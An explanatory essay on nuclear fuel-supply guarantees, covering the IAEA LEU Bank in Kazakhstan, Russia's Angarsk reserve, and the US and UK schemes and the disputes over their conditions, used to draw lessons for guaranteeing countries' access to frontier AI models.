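# What international fuel-supply assurance schemes teach about guaranteeing access to AI

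## Why states ask for supply guarantees, for reactor fuel and for AI

A supply assurance is a promise, backed by some mechanism, that a country will keep receiving a good it cannot make itself, or will receive a replacement if its supplier stops. Governments have worked on such promises for nuclear reactor fuel since the 1950s. Most countries with nuclear power buy their fuel abroad, because few states run the plants that produce it. Those few want to limit the spread of the plants, which can also make material for a bomb, and have hoped that guaranteed fuel would give other countries less reason to build their own. States are now asking for similar assurances about artificial intelligence. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and in June 2026 the United States withdrew access to them from all foreign nationals for 18 days.

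### Enrichment and reloads

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the element that differ in weight. The lighter, U-235, splits readily and releases energy, but it makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Most reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a reference page from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. Operators turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, tall cylinders whose rotors spin at 50,000 turns a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift outwards, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in U-235. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, a plant links hundreds or thousands of them and passes the enriched gas from one to the next.

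The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material and promotes civil nuclear energy, classes uranium below 20 per cent U-235 as low-enriched uranium, or LEU. Weapon designers want more than 90 per cent. Most of the work of enriching uranium from 0.7 to 90 per cent is done by the time it reaches 5 per cent, because the number of U-238 atoms for each U-235 atom has by then fallen from about 140 to 19.

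*On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), by the physicist John Holdren, shows how much of the enrichment work for a bomb goes into making reactor fuel. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). Starting from natural uranium, it takes 7.29 SWU to make a kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent, and about 202 SWU to make a kilogram of bomb material enriched to 93 per cent. A plant can also make that kilogram of bomb material from 19.7 kilograms of reactor fuel, which already contain 143.6 SWU of work, by adding only 58 SWU. A state that has made enough reactor fuel for a weapon, and enriched no further, has therefore done 71 per cent of the enrichment work.

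A large reactor uses about 20,000 kilograms of LEU a year, which some 2,900 modern centrifuges can supply. On Holdren's figures, the same machines could enrich enough for about 15 bombs of the simplest design each year, or roughly twice as many of a more efficient one. It is hard to infer a state's purpose from its enrichment capacity. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran had too few centrifuges to fuel its one power reactor, and Russia supplied that reactor's fuel anyway. Holdren thinks Iran most likely wanted a weapon option, a start on fuel for future reactors, and a hedge against a Russian cut-off. A believable fuel guarantee could have dealt only with the last of these, though it would also have removed a respectable reason for building the plant.

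Countries that do not enrich uranium depend on suppliers abroad for each reload, the batch of fresh fuel that operators put in when they refuel. Operators replace about a third of the core every 12 to 24 months, and every 18 months at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, according to its operator, ENEC. A reload for a 1,000-megawatt reactor is about 30 tonnes of LEU, based on the IAEA's figure of 90 tonnes for three reloads. LEU keeps for years in a steel cylinder, and uranium holds so much energy that utilities can easily store a large supply on site (IAEA, 2025). A buyer whose supplier stops delivering therefore usually has months to find another.

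A state that buys enriched uranium has few suppliers to choose from. At the end of 2024, 417 reactors were running in 31 states. Four companies held almost all of the world's enrichment capacity in 2022, according to the World Nuclear Association: Rosatom in Russia (44 per cent), the British-Dutch-German Urenco, CNNC in China and Orano in France.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, sets the terms on which countries use nuclear technology. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 kept their weapons and agreed to negotiate disarmament. The other parties renounced weapons and accepted safeguards, which are IAEA accounting and inspections to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to bombs. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state accepts these checks on all its peaceful nuclear material. In return,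 Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

The treaty does not forbid enrichment. In *Towards a Safer World*, published in The Economist in 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, pointed out that a state without nuclear weapons may lawfully own enrichment plants and even weapon-grade material. He added that most experts believed a state with the full set of fuel plants could build a weapon within months of deciding to. Inspectors can establish that a government has kept its promise so far, but not what it will do after an election, a coup or a war. Other states cannot simply ban the plants, because many governments read Article IV as protecting the right to have them. They have to persuade states not to build them, and a guarantee of fuel is the main thing suppliers have had to offer.

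### The fuel bank, from Eisenhower to ElBaradei

The idea is as old as civil nuclear power. In 1946 the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, to hand all nuclear activity to an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. President Eisenhower made a smaller proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953. He asked governments to give uranium from their stockpiles to a new international agency, which would keep "such a bank of fissionable material" safe and allocate it to medicine, farming and electricity (quoted in Rauf, 2015). The agency was founded in 1957 without the bank. The US Congress preferred to supply partners directly, under American conditions.

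Interest in supply guarantees revived after India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, while the oil crisis was pushing governments towards reactors. Several international studies followed, including the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (1977–80), which considered a network of suppliers who would stand in for one another and an international fuel bank. An IAEA Committee on Assurances of Supply debated principles and emergency mechanisms from 1980 to 1987, then suspended its work without agreeing on either.

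An expert group convened by ElBaradei reviewed these efforts in the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005). It noted that most of the schemes had been technically feasible and, on the demand forecasts of the day, economically attractive. They failed mainly because governments could not agree which non-proliferation commitments should entitle a state to take part. In the Committee on Assurances of Supply, many countries without nuclear power rejected any piecemeal deal. Reactor orders then slowed and the issue seemed less urgent, but the dispute over conditions later returned.

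ElBaradei reopened the subject in a 2003 article, when by some estimates 35 to 40 countries knew how to make a nuclear weapon. He wanted enrichment, and the separation of plutonium from spent fuel, to take place only in plants under multinational control. "Above all", he wrote, this would require an assurance that legitimate users could get their supplies. He later put the guarantee first, followed by multilateral control of new plants and then the conversion of existing ones. This order made sense as a way to bargain, since states would see the benefit before anyone asked them to give something up.

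A dozen proposals followed by 2007. *Fuel for Thought* (Rauf and Vovchok, 2008) lists them. Some governments offered material. The United States, for example, said it would dilute up to 17 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into low-enriched uranium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million towards a stock that the IAEA would own, provided that member states added $100 million. Britain suggested "enrichment bonds", under which a government would commit in advance not to block exports once the IAEA had found that certain conditions were met. Russia began setting up an international enrichment centre in Siberia, and Germany wanted a new plant on extraterritorial ground. Japan asked only for an information system to help prevent interruptions.

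The proposals differed most over what a state had to give up. The American offer was for states that forgo enrichment, and a joint plan by six supplier states had a similar limit. IAEA officials, by contrast, said no state would have to give up any right under the treaty. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, wondered at the time whether the proposals would be shelved like those of three decades earlier.

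### The three layers of 2007

In June 2007 ElBaradei gave the IAEA's Board of Governors, its political decision-making body, a report of more than 90 pages on the options. Tariq Rauf, who coordinated the work, described its framework that October. The design question, according to *Assurances of Supply* (Rauf, 2007), was what to add to the existing market so that states would see no need for their own fuel plants.

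The first layer is the market. The 2005 expert group found that in two years a single Finnish power plant had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. A buyer with that many suppliers hardly needs a guarantee. The second layer would be promises by enrichment companies, fuel fabricators and their governments to step in if a supplier cut off a customer for political reasons and the customer met criteria agreed in advance. Fabricators matter because they tailor fuel assemblies to the individual reactor, so a country with plenty of LEU but nobody to fabricate it still has no fuel. The third layer, for states that the first two did not reassure, would be a physical reserve of LEU, held in one or several places as a last resort.

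Much of this came from industry. In 2006 a World Nuclear Association working group that included the four main enrichment companies proposed a "guarantee-in-depth", by analogy with the successive barriers that engineers build into a reactor. The IAEA's version covers only one kind of failure. It does not apply when a supplier stops because of bankruptcy, an accident, a price dispute with the customer, or the customer's breach of its non-proliferation commitments.

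### The commitment problem

That last exclusion exists because any supply guarantee has to address two opposite worries. Suppose country B runs one reactor on fuel from country A. Building its own enrichment plant would cost B $100 million a year more than buying fuel. If A stopped deliveries and B found no other seller, the idle reactor would cost B $1 billion. (These figures are invented.) On cost alone, B should keep buying as long as it thinks the chance of a cut-off in any year is below one in ten, since a tenth of $1 billion is $100 million.

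Suppose A keeps the right to stop supply whenever it likes. A's ministers may sincerely promise not to, but B has to consider their successors and future disputes over trade or territory. B's estimate of the chance of a cutoff rises above one in ten, so it builds the plant, which A wanted to prevent. If A instead gives up the right entirely, B can buy fuel without fearing a cutoff, but A can no longer threaten one if B turns the fuel towards a weapon.

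A promise that A may break only for misuse avoids both outcomes. But somebody has to decide what counts as misuse and whether it has happened, and if A decides, B is no better off than before. The 2005 expert group acknowledged the risk that a supplier might cut off fuel to gain leverage for reasons unrelated to weapons. It also noted that a reserve made up only of suppliers' promises would be held in the countries that worried buyers trust least. It expected buyers to demand, among other conditions, a neutral process for judging whether a state that had lost its supplier was in good standing. The group wanted the IAEA's opinion to be decisive wherever a supplier state held a consent right, the legal power to approve or block later transfers of what it had sold. It predicted that the holders of these rights would not readily give them up.

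The three layers do little to make A less likely to stop deliveries, but with other sellers, substitute suppliers and a reserve in place, a cut-off costs B far less than $1 billion. A state that has broken its safeguards commitments cannot use the second and third layers, so much of the deterrent against misuse remains. The arrangement is weak because the suppliers may all take the same side in a political quarrel. The expert group listed four ordinary reasons for building an enrichment plant: economic independence, bad experience with suppliers, prestige, and the hope of a commercial edge. A guarantee addresses only the first two.

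### How a country gets frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it on large numbers of specialised chips, producing a very large file of numbers called weights. Users abroad can reach such a model in two ways. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can refuse a customer or a whole country at any time, and a government with legal authority over the provider can order it to do so. With open weights, the developer publishes the file. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, and nobody can recall it, though the developer can decline to publish the next one.

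A country may also try to build its own model, but the chips it needs are subject to export controls. By 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already blocking the sale of certain AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes the barriers to developing advanced AI as high, and notes that many societies lack the computing power and trained people even to use it well. It also cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Older capabilities therefore quickly become cheap, but a country that wants the latest ones has to keep pace with the spending of the leading companies, and few can.

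Most governments are thus in B's position, but with less warning. A reactor operator who loses a supplier still has the fuel in the core and perhaps a reload in store, whereas a ministry or hospital that has built its work around a hosted model has no reserve and can lose the service the same afternoon. After the June suspension gave them an actual example of a cut-off, governments began to ask how far they could rely on a provider's promise.

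The idea of borrowing from the nuclear case predates the suspension. Ho and colleagues proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international partnership to spread access to advanced models, and named the IAEA's fuel bank among its precedents. They expected difficulty because a model that helps a chemist may also help someone making poison. Hatz's *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, an essay series on what Eisenhower's bargain implies for AI, adds that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. An IAEA inspector can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample and compare it with 5, 20 or 90 per cent. There is no comparable number for an AI model, so misuse, the one ground for cut-off that both sides in the example could accept, is harder to define and prove.

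Seventy years of fuel diplomacy still provide the fullest evidence on how such promises work out in practice. The historical questions are which grounds for cutting off supply receiving states accepted and which they refused, who decided when supplier and customer disagreed about the facts, and whether countries with a guarantee refrained from enriching uranium themselves. It is also an open question how much of the answer carries over from uranium hexafluoride, which is shipped in cylinders, to AI, a service that runs on someone else's computers.

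## How the nuclear fuel reserves work

Four of the schemes that followed ElBaradei's 2003 article came into operation. Russia keeps 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium (LEU) available to the IAEA at Angarsk, in Siberia. The IAEA owns another 90 tonnes, called the LEU Bank, which it stores at a metals plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The United States has a national stock called the American Assured Fuel Supply. Britain offers the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, a promise about its own export licences that isn't backed by a uranium stock. Rauf dates the Angarsk reserve to March 2010, the British scheme to March 2011 and the American one to August 2011. The LEU Bank received its first uranium in October 2019.

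The four differ in how far a country that has lost its supplier still has to rely on the goodwill of one government.

| | Angarsk reserve | IAEA LEU Bank | American Assured Fuel Supply | UK Nuclear Fuel Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 120 tonnes | 90 tonnes | About 230 tonnes at its opening | No stock; covers enrichment contracts |
| Owner | Russia, until handover in St Petersburg | IAEA | US government | No stock to own |
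| Who orders release | IAEA Director General | IAEA Director General | US government | Nobody; Britain promises not to interrupt exports if the IAEA finds the conditions met |
| Whose export law applies | Russia's; the government has promised the licences in advance | Kazakhstan's, but its export bans do not apply to IAEA property | United States' | Britain's |
| Price | Average of recent spot prices, due on delivery | Full cost of restocking, due before shipment | Market price | Price in the commercial contract |
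| How it can end | One year's notice by either side, for any reason | Notice a year before a ten-year term expires; one year's notice for a material breach; mutual consent | US government decision | Terms agreed with each customer country |

### Russian uranium at the IAEA's call

*Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011) reprints the agreement that Russia and the IAEA signed in March 2010. Russia must keep 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound in which the industry enriches and ships uranium, at between 2 and 4.95 per cent U-235. At least a third must be at 4.95 per cent. Russia owns the material and pays for storing and safeguarding it. When the IAEA's Director General sends a notification, the Russian government must deliver the requested amount to the port of St Petersburg. There the IAEA takes ownership and immediately transfers it to the receiving country,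 to minimise the agency's liability for an accident.

The Director General does not have to ask the Board of Governors before releasing uranium from the Angarsk reserve. According to Anton Khlopkov's account of the Russian schemes in Yudin's volume, this is because a government that had cut off the customer might sit on the Board and try to block the release. Russia has no right to refuse either. The uranium needs a Russian export licence, but the government has committed in advance to arranging all the necessary licences in good time. If Russia broke that commitment, the IAEA would have no uranium at Angarsk to fall back on, and its only remedy under the agreement would be consultations between the two sides.

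The buyer pays an average of recent spot prices, the published prices for immediate delivery. Khlopkov gives an estimate of $300 million for the whole reserve in early 2011, so a 30-tonne reload would then have cost about $75 million. The scheme protects buyers from a lack of sellers, but not from high prices.

Either side can end the agreement with a year's notice, without giving a reason. Russia would still have to deliver during that year, when a reactor typically needs at most one reload, and would then keep the uranium. Even if neither side ends the agreement, the reserve might work only once, because after a release the two sides have to discuss refilling it but do not have to refill it.

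By accepting these weaknesses, the IAEA got a reserve fairly quickly and at no cost to itself. Russia proposed the reserve in June 2007 and had filled it by November 2010. Russia already had an enrichment plant at the site and spent only about $1 million on the storage facility. Running costs are in the hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Officials from the IAEA and Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, spent almost three years negotiating the release mechanism, the eligibility criteria and liability for accidents. The IAEA Board approved the draft in November 2009 by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions.

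### IAEA uranium on Kazakh soil

The uranium in the LEU Bank already belongs to the IAEA, so no government has to hand it over. But the IAEA does not control the police, railways or nuclear regulator of Kazakhstan, where the uranium is stored. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), the law that ratified the host agreement of August 2015, contains the terms meant to deal with this.

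Kazakh law applies to the bank except where the agreement provides otherwise, and the exceptions cover the most important parts of a release. No Kazakh court, ministry or legislature may seize or expropriate the uranium. Import and export bans do not apply to it, and Kazakhstan may not obstruct its movement. Kazakh inspectors can enter the store to check safety, plant staff to do their work, and emergency crews to respond to a crisis. Anyone else needs the Director General's consent.

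The IAEA pays one euro a year for storage and also pays to buy and ship the uranium. Kazakhstan pays for electricity, heating and the staff it provides. It also contributed $400,000 and the services of its national guard, according to Power Technology, a trade magazine. The magazine's report on the opening presented IAEA ownership as essential, because a stock that no country owns cannot be used as a political weapon.

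Access to the IAEA's reserve in Kazakhstan depends on transport routes as well as ownership. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the nearest port, St Petersburg, is several thousand kilometres away by rail through Russia. In June 2015 the IAEA and Rosatom signed a transit agreement under which, Rauf reports, Russia may not interfere with the cargo, restrict it or tax it. World Nuclear News' *Chinese transit assured for LEU Bank* describes a later agreement with China that opened a second route. Without it, a country that had lost its Russian supplier would still have depended on Russia for both reserves, because one needs a Russian export licence and fuel from the other would have had to cross Russia by rail. This situation is plausible because Russia is the largest enricher.

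The host agreement is also harder to end than the one for Angarsk. Under the IAEA's official text, it runs for ten years from its entry into force, which Republic of Kazakhstan records give as 31 January 2017. It then renews for ten years at a time unless one side gives written notice at least a year before a term expires. Within a term, one side can leave without the other's consent only over a material breach, and then only after a year. Kazakhstan would pay to move the bank abroad if its own breach had forced the move, and the IAEA would pay if the agreement had expired. The IAEA would still own the uranium in both cases.

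### One request, step by step

Take country B from the earlier example, with its one reactor and its supplier in country A. Suppose that in January A's government refuses an export licence for the LEU that B needs for a reload in September. (The dates are invented.)

B first has to show a disruption. The IAEA's criteria require "exceptional circumstances impacting availability and/or transfer" of the fuel. In remarks published by the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor as Director General, spoke of an "unforeseen, non-commercial disruption" when signing the host agreement. A refused licence would easily qualify, unlike a dispute over the bill, and the Director General has to judge the cases in between. Khlopkov describes the test that officials settled on for Angarsk, which requires evidence that proves the claim on its face and no clear information to the contrary. This low bar is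 sensible because A is unlikely to help B document why A refused.

B then has to meet a much tougher requirement and show that it cannot get LEU from the commercial market, from another government or by any other means. The published criteria do not specify how many sellers must have refused or how long B must have looked. Presumably B would ask the other enrichment companies and the traders and collect their answers. If one of them offered LEU at double the usual price, B would seem not to qualify. The bank is therefore useful mainly when the big sellers act together, or when something such as a war or a payment ban blocks all of them at once. The criteria that Khlopkov lists for Angarsk contain no such test, although Russia also described its reserve as a last resort.

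The country requesting fuel must also have a clean safeguards record. The Director General decides whether it meets all the criteria and keeps the Board informed, but does not need a Board vote. The Board has some indirect influence, because a country is ineligible while the Board is considering a safeguards issue about it.

Next, B signs a supply agreement with the IAEA. B promises to use the LEU only to make fuel for the power plant that lost its supply, and to accept other limits on what it does with the material. Under the arrangement Rauf describes, B takes ownership of the LEU at the gate of the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, where the bank is, and is responsible from there for transport and any accident.

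B must then pay the full cost of restocking the bank before any uranium is shipped. Charging the full cost protects the next applicant better than the Angarsk terms do. If the crisis that cut off B has also raised the world price, B pays the higher price. The published rules offer no credit, so a poor country might pass every legal test and still be unable to pay.

Once the money has arrived, the Ulba plant prepares the cylinders and sends them by train. Under the host agreement, the IAEA must give Kazakhstan a list of the goods at least 90 days before any export, and the route at least 30 days before. If B spent February and March looking for other sellers and applied in April, and the IAEA gave its notice in May, the cylinders could leave in August. A fabricator would still have to turn the uranium hexafluoride into fuel assemblies, but B's reload is due in September. Kazakhstan might waive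 the notice period, or the IAEA might file the list while B was still collecting refusals. Otherwise, B would need enough of its own fuel in store to keep the reactor running until the bank's LEU had been made into fuel assemblies.

### A stockpile and a promise

The American reserve resembles the Russian one at Angarsk, except that the IAEA has no role in it. The US government produced the stock by diluting surplus weapons uranium, as it had offered to do during the earlier round of proposals. It owns the material, decides who gets it and licenses its export. The IAEA lists the Russian reserve and the British assurance among the mechanisms set up with its approval, but mentions the American stock separately. The American reserve offers some reassurance to a country that fears a Russian cut-off, but none to a country that fears an American one.

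Britain's scheme protects an existing supply contract instead of providing replacement fuel. It puts the earlier idea of enrichment bonds into practice. A foreign utility signs an ordinary contract with an enrichment company in Britain, and the British government promises the customer's government not to interrupt it. The promise does not help if the plant breaks down, the customer buys from someone else, or another country blocks the shipment.

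Its advantages come from the same feature. It costs almost nothing and requires no store, host country or transit treaty. Unlike a stockpile, which runs out, it can cover all of a customer's reactors for the length of the contract. It is also the only one of the four designs that would suit a good that can't be stockpiled.

A stock reduces the harm a cut-off does to B. The British promise makes a cut-off less likely, but B still has to trust later British ministers to keep it. Angarsk combines the two methods, since the uranium exists but reaches the customer only if Russia keeps a promise about licences like Britain's. The LEU Bank is the only one of the four in which no enriching state owns the material or licenses its export. That independence depended on the terms on which the IAEA could buy the uranium.

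### The dispute over flags

States that export uranium usually attach conditions to it, including consent rights, which the trade calls flags. These obligations are hard to remove and follow the material through later processing, so a cylinder of LEU may carry the flags of both the country that mined the uranium and the country that enriched it. In August 2026 the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads asked about future supplies of US-origin uranium without such obligations, for defence purposes. The World Nuclear Association's *US Nuclear Fuel Cycle* puts the potential need at about 4 million pounds a year from the 2030s.

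An ordinary utility can operate with flags on its fuel, but they could defeat the bank's purpose. Suppose the bank held LEU that A had enriched, with A's flag attached, and A then cut off B. B would apply to the bank and the Director General would approve the request, but A could veto the release.

In 2009 ElBaradei tried to rule out such restrictions by stating that the IAEA would buy by open tender, from vendors able to supply LEU free of conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. According to Rauf, some supplier states later suggested that the IAEA would have to respect any obligations attached to the LEU it bought, including the need for the supplier's consent before LEU went to a member state. The Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, objected and insisted that it would release LEU solely under the IAEA's Statute and the Board's decisions, because an assurance that a supplier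 could veto would not be credible. Russia had already set a precedent at Angarsk by authorising the IAEA to pass Russian uranium to any state that met the criteria.

The suppliers had a case for keeping their consent rights, which help governments make sure that their exports do not end up in a weapon. A government that waives these rights for one buyer can also expect others to ask for the same. Rauf answers that the IAEA imposes stricter conditions on a receiving state than any national export controls or the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting states coordinate their rules. If he is right, a supplier can give up its veto without losing protection against misuse. It would lose only the freedom to refuse for other reasons, which fuel guarantees are meant to remove.

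The model supply agreement nevertheless allowed for flags. Under one of its clauses, the LEU remains subject to any conditions that the IAEA needs to meet its obligations to the states where the uranium originated or was processed. Whether this clause passed a flag on to B would therefore depend on whether the IAEA had accepted one in its contracts to buy the uranium.

### Buying the uranium

Rauf thought buying directly from governments was safest, because companies, traders and brokers might sell LEU encumbered by debts, disputes or consent rights. The IAEA instead held an open tender, and in November 2018 it announced contracts with Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's national atomic company, and the French company Orano. This was the agency's largest procurement since its foundation, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*.

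Orano's shipment of 32 cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019, and Kazatomprom's 28 followed on 10 December. The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium* reports that the second shipment was Kazakh uranium enriched at a Russian plant. It came by train, and IAEA experts checked it at the Ulba plant before accepting it. This fits Rauf's advice that the IAEA should take ownership only at the bank and leave the transport risks to the seller.

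Outsiders have to infer what the contracts say about consent rights. When member states asked about the purchase plans, the Secretariat cited the confidentiality of its procurement policy, for which Rauf criticised it in 2015. The IAEA's published release criteria do not require a supplier's consent. Under the published rules, a receiving state that wants to enrich the LEU further or pass it on appears to need only the IAEA's agreement. This suggests that the Secretariat won the argument. It probably helped that Russia, which enriched the uranium in nearly half of the cylinders, had accepted the same principle for its own reserve.

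### Thirteen years and $150 million

The bank cost $150 million, according to Dalton's *First Delivery Sees $150 Million Kazakhstan Facility Become Operational* (2019), and was funded entirely by voluntary contributions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gave $50 million, with money from the investor Warren Buffett. The United States gave $49 million, the European Union up to $25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*.

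The main delays came from disagreement on the IAEA's Board, not from lack of money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative made its offer in September 2006, with a 2008 deadline for member states to provide $100 million and for the IAEA to decide to go ahead. Pledges had passed $100 million by May 2009, but the Board could not agree, and the Director General had to ask for three extensions before the Board approved the bank in December 2010.

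Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed the host agreement another four years and eight months later. Negotiations took nearly three and a half of those years, which Rauf blames on both sides' inexperience and the IAEA's demands. The agency had made host agreements before, but never for a store of nuclear material that it owned, according to Zoryana Vovchok, an IAEA policy officer who wrote the legal study in Yudin's volume. Officials had to combine the immunities of an international headquarters with the rules on safety, security and accident liability that apply to a nuclear site.

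The IAEA originally meant to open the bank by the end of 2014, but ratification took until the end of 2016, and the first cylinders arrived almost three years after that. Russia, which already had the uranium, the site and the legal authority, needed about three and a half years to set up a larger reserve.

### Three reloads out of 380

The LEU Bank holds enough uranium for three reactor reloads, while Rauf estimates that the market supplies more than 380 a year. The bank could therefore replace less than 0.8 per cent of annual supply, or about three days' worth. At the same 30 tonnes per reload, the Angarsk reserve would add four more, although Sergey Kiriyenko, then head of Rosatom, spoke in 2007 of only two loads.

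This helps small customers more than large ones. Country B, with one reactor that refuels every 18 months, could run on three reloads for four and a half years, probably long enough to find another supplier or outlast a dispute. Ukraine had 15 reactors in 2011, when it was a shareholder in the enrichment centre at Angarsk, and the bank's stock would have refuelled a fifth of them once. The published criteria also contain no rule for which country comes first if several apply together, as they well might if a major supplier stopped exporting.

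A much bigger stock would worry the companies that sell enriched uranium, and one of the IAEA's key principles is that the bank must not distort the market. It was more practical to make the small stock suit as many customers as possible. Reactors need LEU at different enrichment levels, and Rauf calculated in 2015 how to divide 90 tonnes among three of them. With more than half at 4.95 per cent, most of the rest at 3.2 per cent and a little at 1.6 per cent, the bank could provide at least one reload for every reactor design then on the market.

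### The record of use

No country has asked for LEU from the bank since it opened, according to the Ulba plant in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. There is also no public report of a release from Angarsk or the American stock to a country that had lost its supplier. A country that can still buy LEU elsewhere does not qualify for the bank, so one would expect no requests while the market functions. The lack of requests therefore does not show whether the reserves work, but it does leave the procedure untested. No Director General has yet had to decide what counts as proof that every seller has refused, and no Russian official has had to license an export from Angarsk on the IAEA's instruction.

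In September 2025 three IAEA staff members and three outside experts reviewed the bank's safety and security. They concluded that the plant had taken all the necessary measures, according to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025). In June 2026 the broadcaster RFE/RL reported in *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear Deal* that Kazakhstan had come up as a possible custodian for Iran's uranium. The bank could not take Iran's highly enriched material, because the host agreement limits it to LEU enriched to no more than 4.95 per cent.

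The first ten-year term of the host agreement ends on 31 January 2027. To prevent its renewal, Kazakhstan or the IAEA would have had to give notice by the end of January 2026, and no notice is publicly known. Nuclear Engineering International's *Kazakhstan strengthens ties with IAEA* describes a plan for nuclear cooperation up to 2036 that the two signed in May 2026. Neither has publicly confirmed the renewal, but the agreement does not require them to. Unless one of them gave notice in private, the agreement will run until January 2037.

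## Conditions that receiving states accepted and refused

In 2005 and 2006, governments offered guaranteed fuel only to countries that gave up enrichment. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the first reserve in November 2009 without that condition. Most of the remaining conditions were promises that parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had already made.

### Fuel in exchange for renunciation

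Samuel Bodman, the US energy secretary, announced the American reserve to the IAEA's members in September 2005. Two days later, the American ambassador to the agency wrote to ElBaradei that the reserve was only for states that "forego enrichment and reprocessing", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Proposes Nuclear Fuel Safety Net*. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can also be used in bombs, from spent fuel.

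In May 2006 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and the United States sent the IAEA's Board a joint proposal. The agency would first help a country that had lost its supplier to find another, with reserves of enriched uranium as a last resort. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA, Leading Nations Push for Fuel Assurances*, a country would qualify by complying with safeguards, accepting safety standards and renouncing "sensitive fuel cycle activities". That September Sam Nunn, a former US senator, offered $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative in similar terms, for a stock to serve nations that had made the "sovereign choice" to rely on foreign fuel and so had no enrichment plants.

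These suppliers offered the guarantee in exchange for a country not building a plant, so a country that built one anyway would have received the guarantee without doing its part. ElBaradei described much the same bargain in October 2005, when he spoke of assured supply for countries that would "in return, accept not to develop their own independent fuel cycle".

Many receiving states did not think fuel assurances were worth giving up a right that the treaty calls inalienable. The American offer gave them a claim on about ten reloads, shared with every other qualifying country and usable only if their normal supply failed. According to Yudin, some also feared a suppliers' cartel. The treaty already divided states into those allowed nuclear weapons and those not, and they did not want a second division between states that enriched uranium and states that had promised not to.

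Russia wrote the condition into a draft treaty, which opened its enrichment centre at Angarsk to organisations from countries that honoured the Non-Proliferation Treaty and "do not have uranium enrichment facilities on their territory". The centre, which is separate from the fuel reserve at Angarsk, is a company owned by the nuclear firms of the member countries. A 10 per cent stake entitles a member to 60,000 SWU of enrichment a year, about half of what a large reactor needs. Members' staff have no access to the centrifuge technology.

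Khlopkov, in Yudin's volume, lists Argentina, Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Ukraine among the states that told the IAEA they would not give up the right to enrich. Russia and Kazakhstan removed the clause shortly before signing the agreement in May 2007. Under the final text, the centre serves "primarily" members from states that do not develop enrichment plants, so these states get priority, but a state with a plant can still join.

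Kazakhstan objected to the clause even though it was Russia's founding partner and had no enrichment plant. Its reason may have been commercial. Kazakhstan, Canada, Australia and Niger mined more than 70 per cent of the world's uranium in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. A country that exports raw uranium can reasonably want to keep the option of selling it enriched. Resistance to the clause was therefore not limited to states whose intentions worried the suppliers.

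### Twenty-three votes to eight

The Board traditionally decides by consensus. In June 2009 it considered both the Russian reserve and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposal, and approved neither. In November Russia asked for a vote on its own reserve.

The United States supported Russia and, in the State Department cable *Nuclear Fuel Banks* (2009), instructed its embassies to lobby every other member of the Board except Cuba. The embassies were to tell governments that "No state is being asked to give up any rights" and to ask any that could not vote in favour to at least abstain. Washington had dropped the 2005 condition, but the cable's background notes still described fuel assurances as a way to remove an incentive for states to build enrichment and reprocessing plants.

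Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, in Arms Control Today, reports the vote from a diplomat's account. Twenty-three members voted for the reserve. Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against, and India, Kenya and Turkey abstained. The states that withheld support said the arrangement could "erode their Article 4 rights". The resolution included an assurance that it would not affect those rights, but this did not persuade them.

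The opponents gave two kinds of reason, one of them procedural. Argentina's ambassador, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, said that member states should first agree on common principles that would "apply automatically to all the different proposals" (G-77 2009). The group wanted this agreement reached by consensus in the General Conference, where every member state sits, and argued that the Board could take no decision until then. China nevertheless voted for the reserve, as did several members of the group, including Mongolia, Peru and Cameroon.

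A consensus rule would have let a single state block every scheme, and the Committee on Assurances of Supply had spent seven years looking for common principles without success. But the group had reason to worry about precedents. Rosatom and IAEA officials negotiated the eligibility criteria for one Russian stockpile, and Khlopkov reports that the agency then used them in designing its own LEU Bank. The British scheme contains nearly the same list. The Russian terms thus became standard without the general debate the group had asked for.

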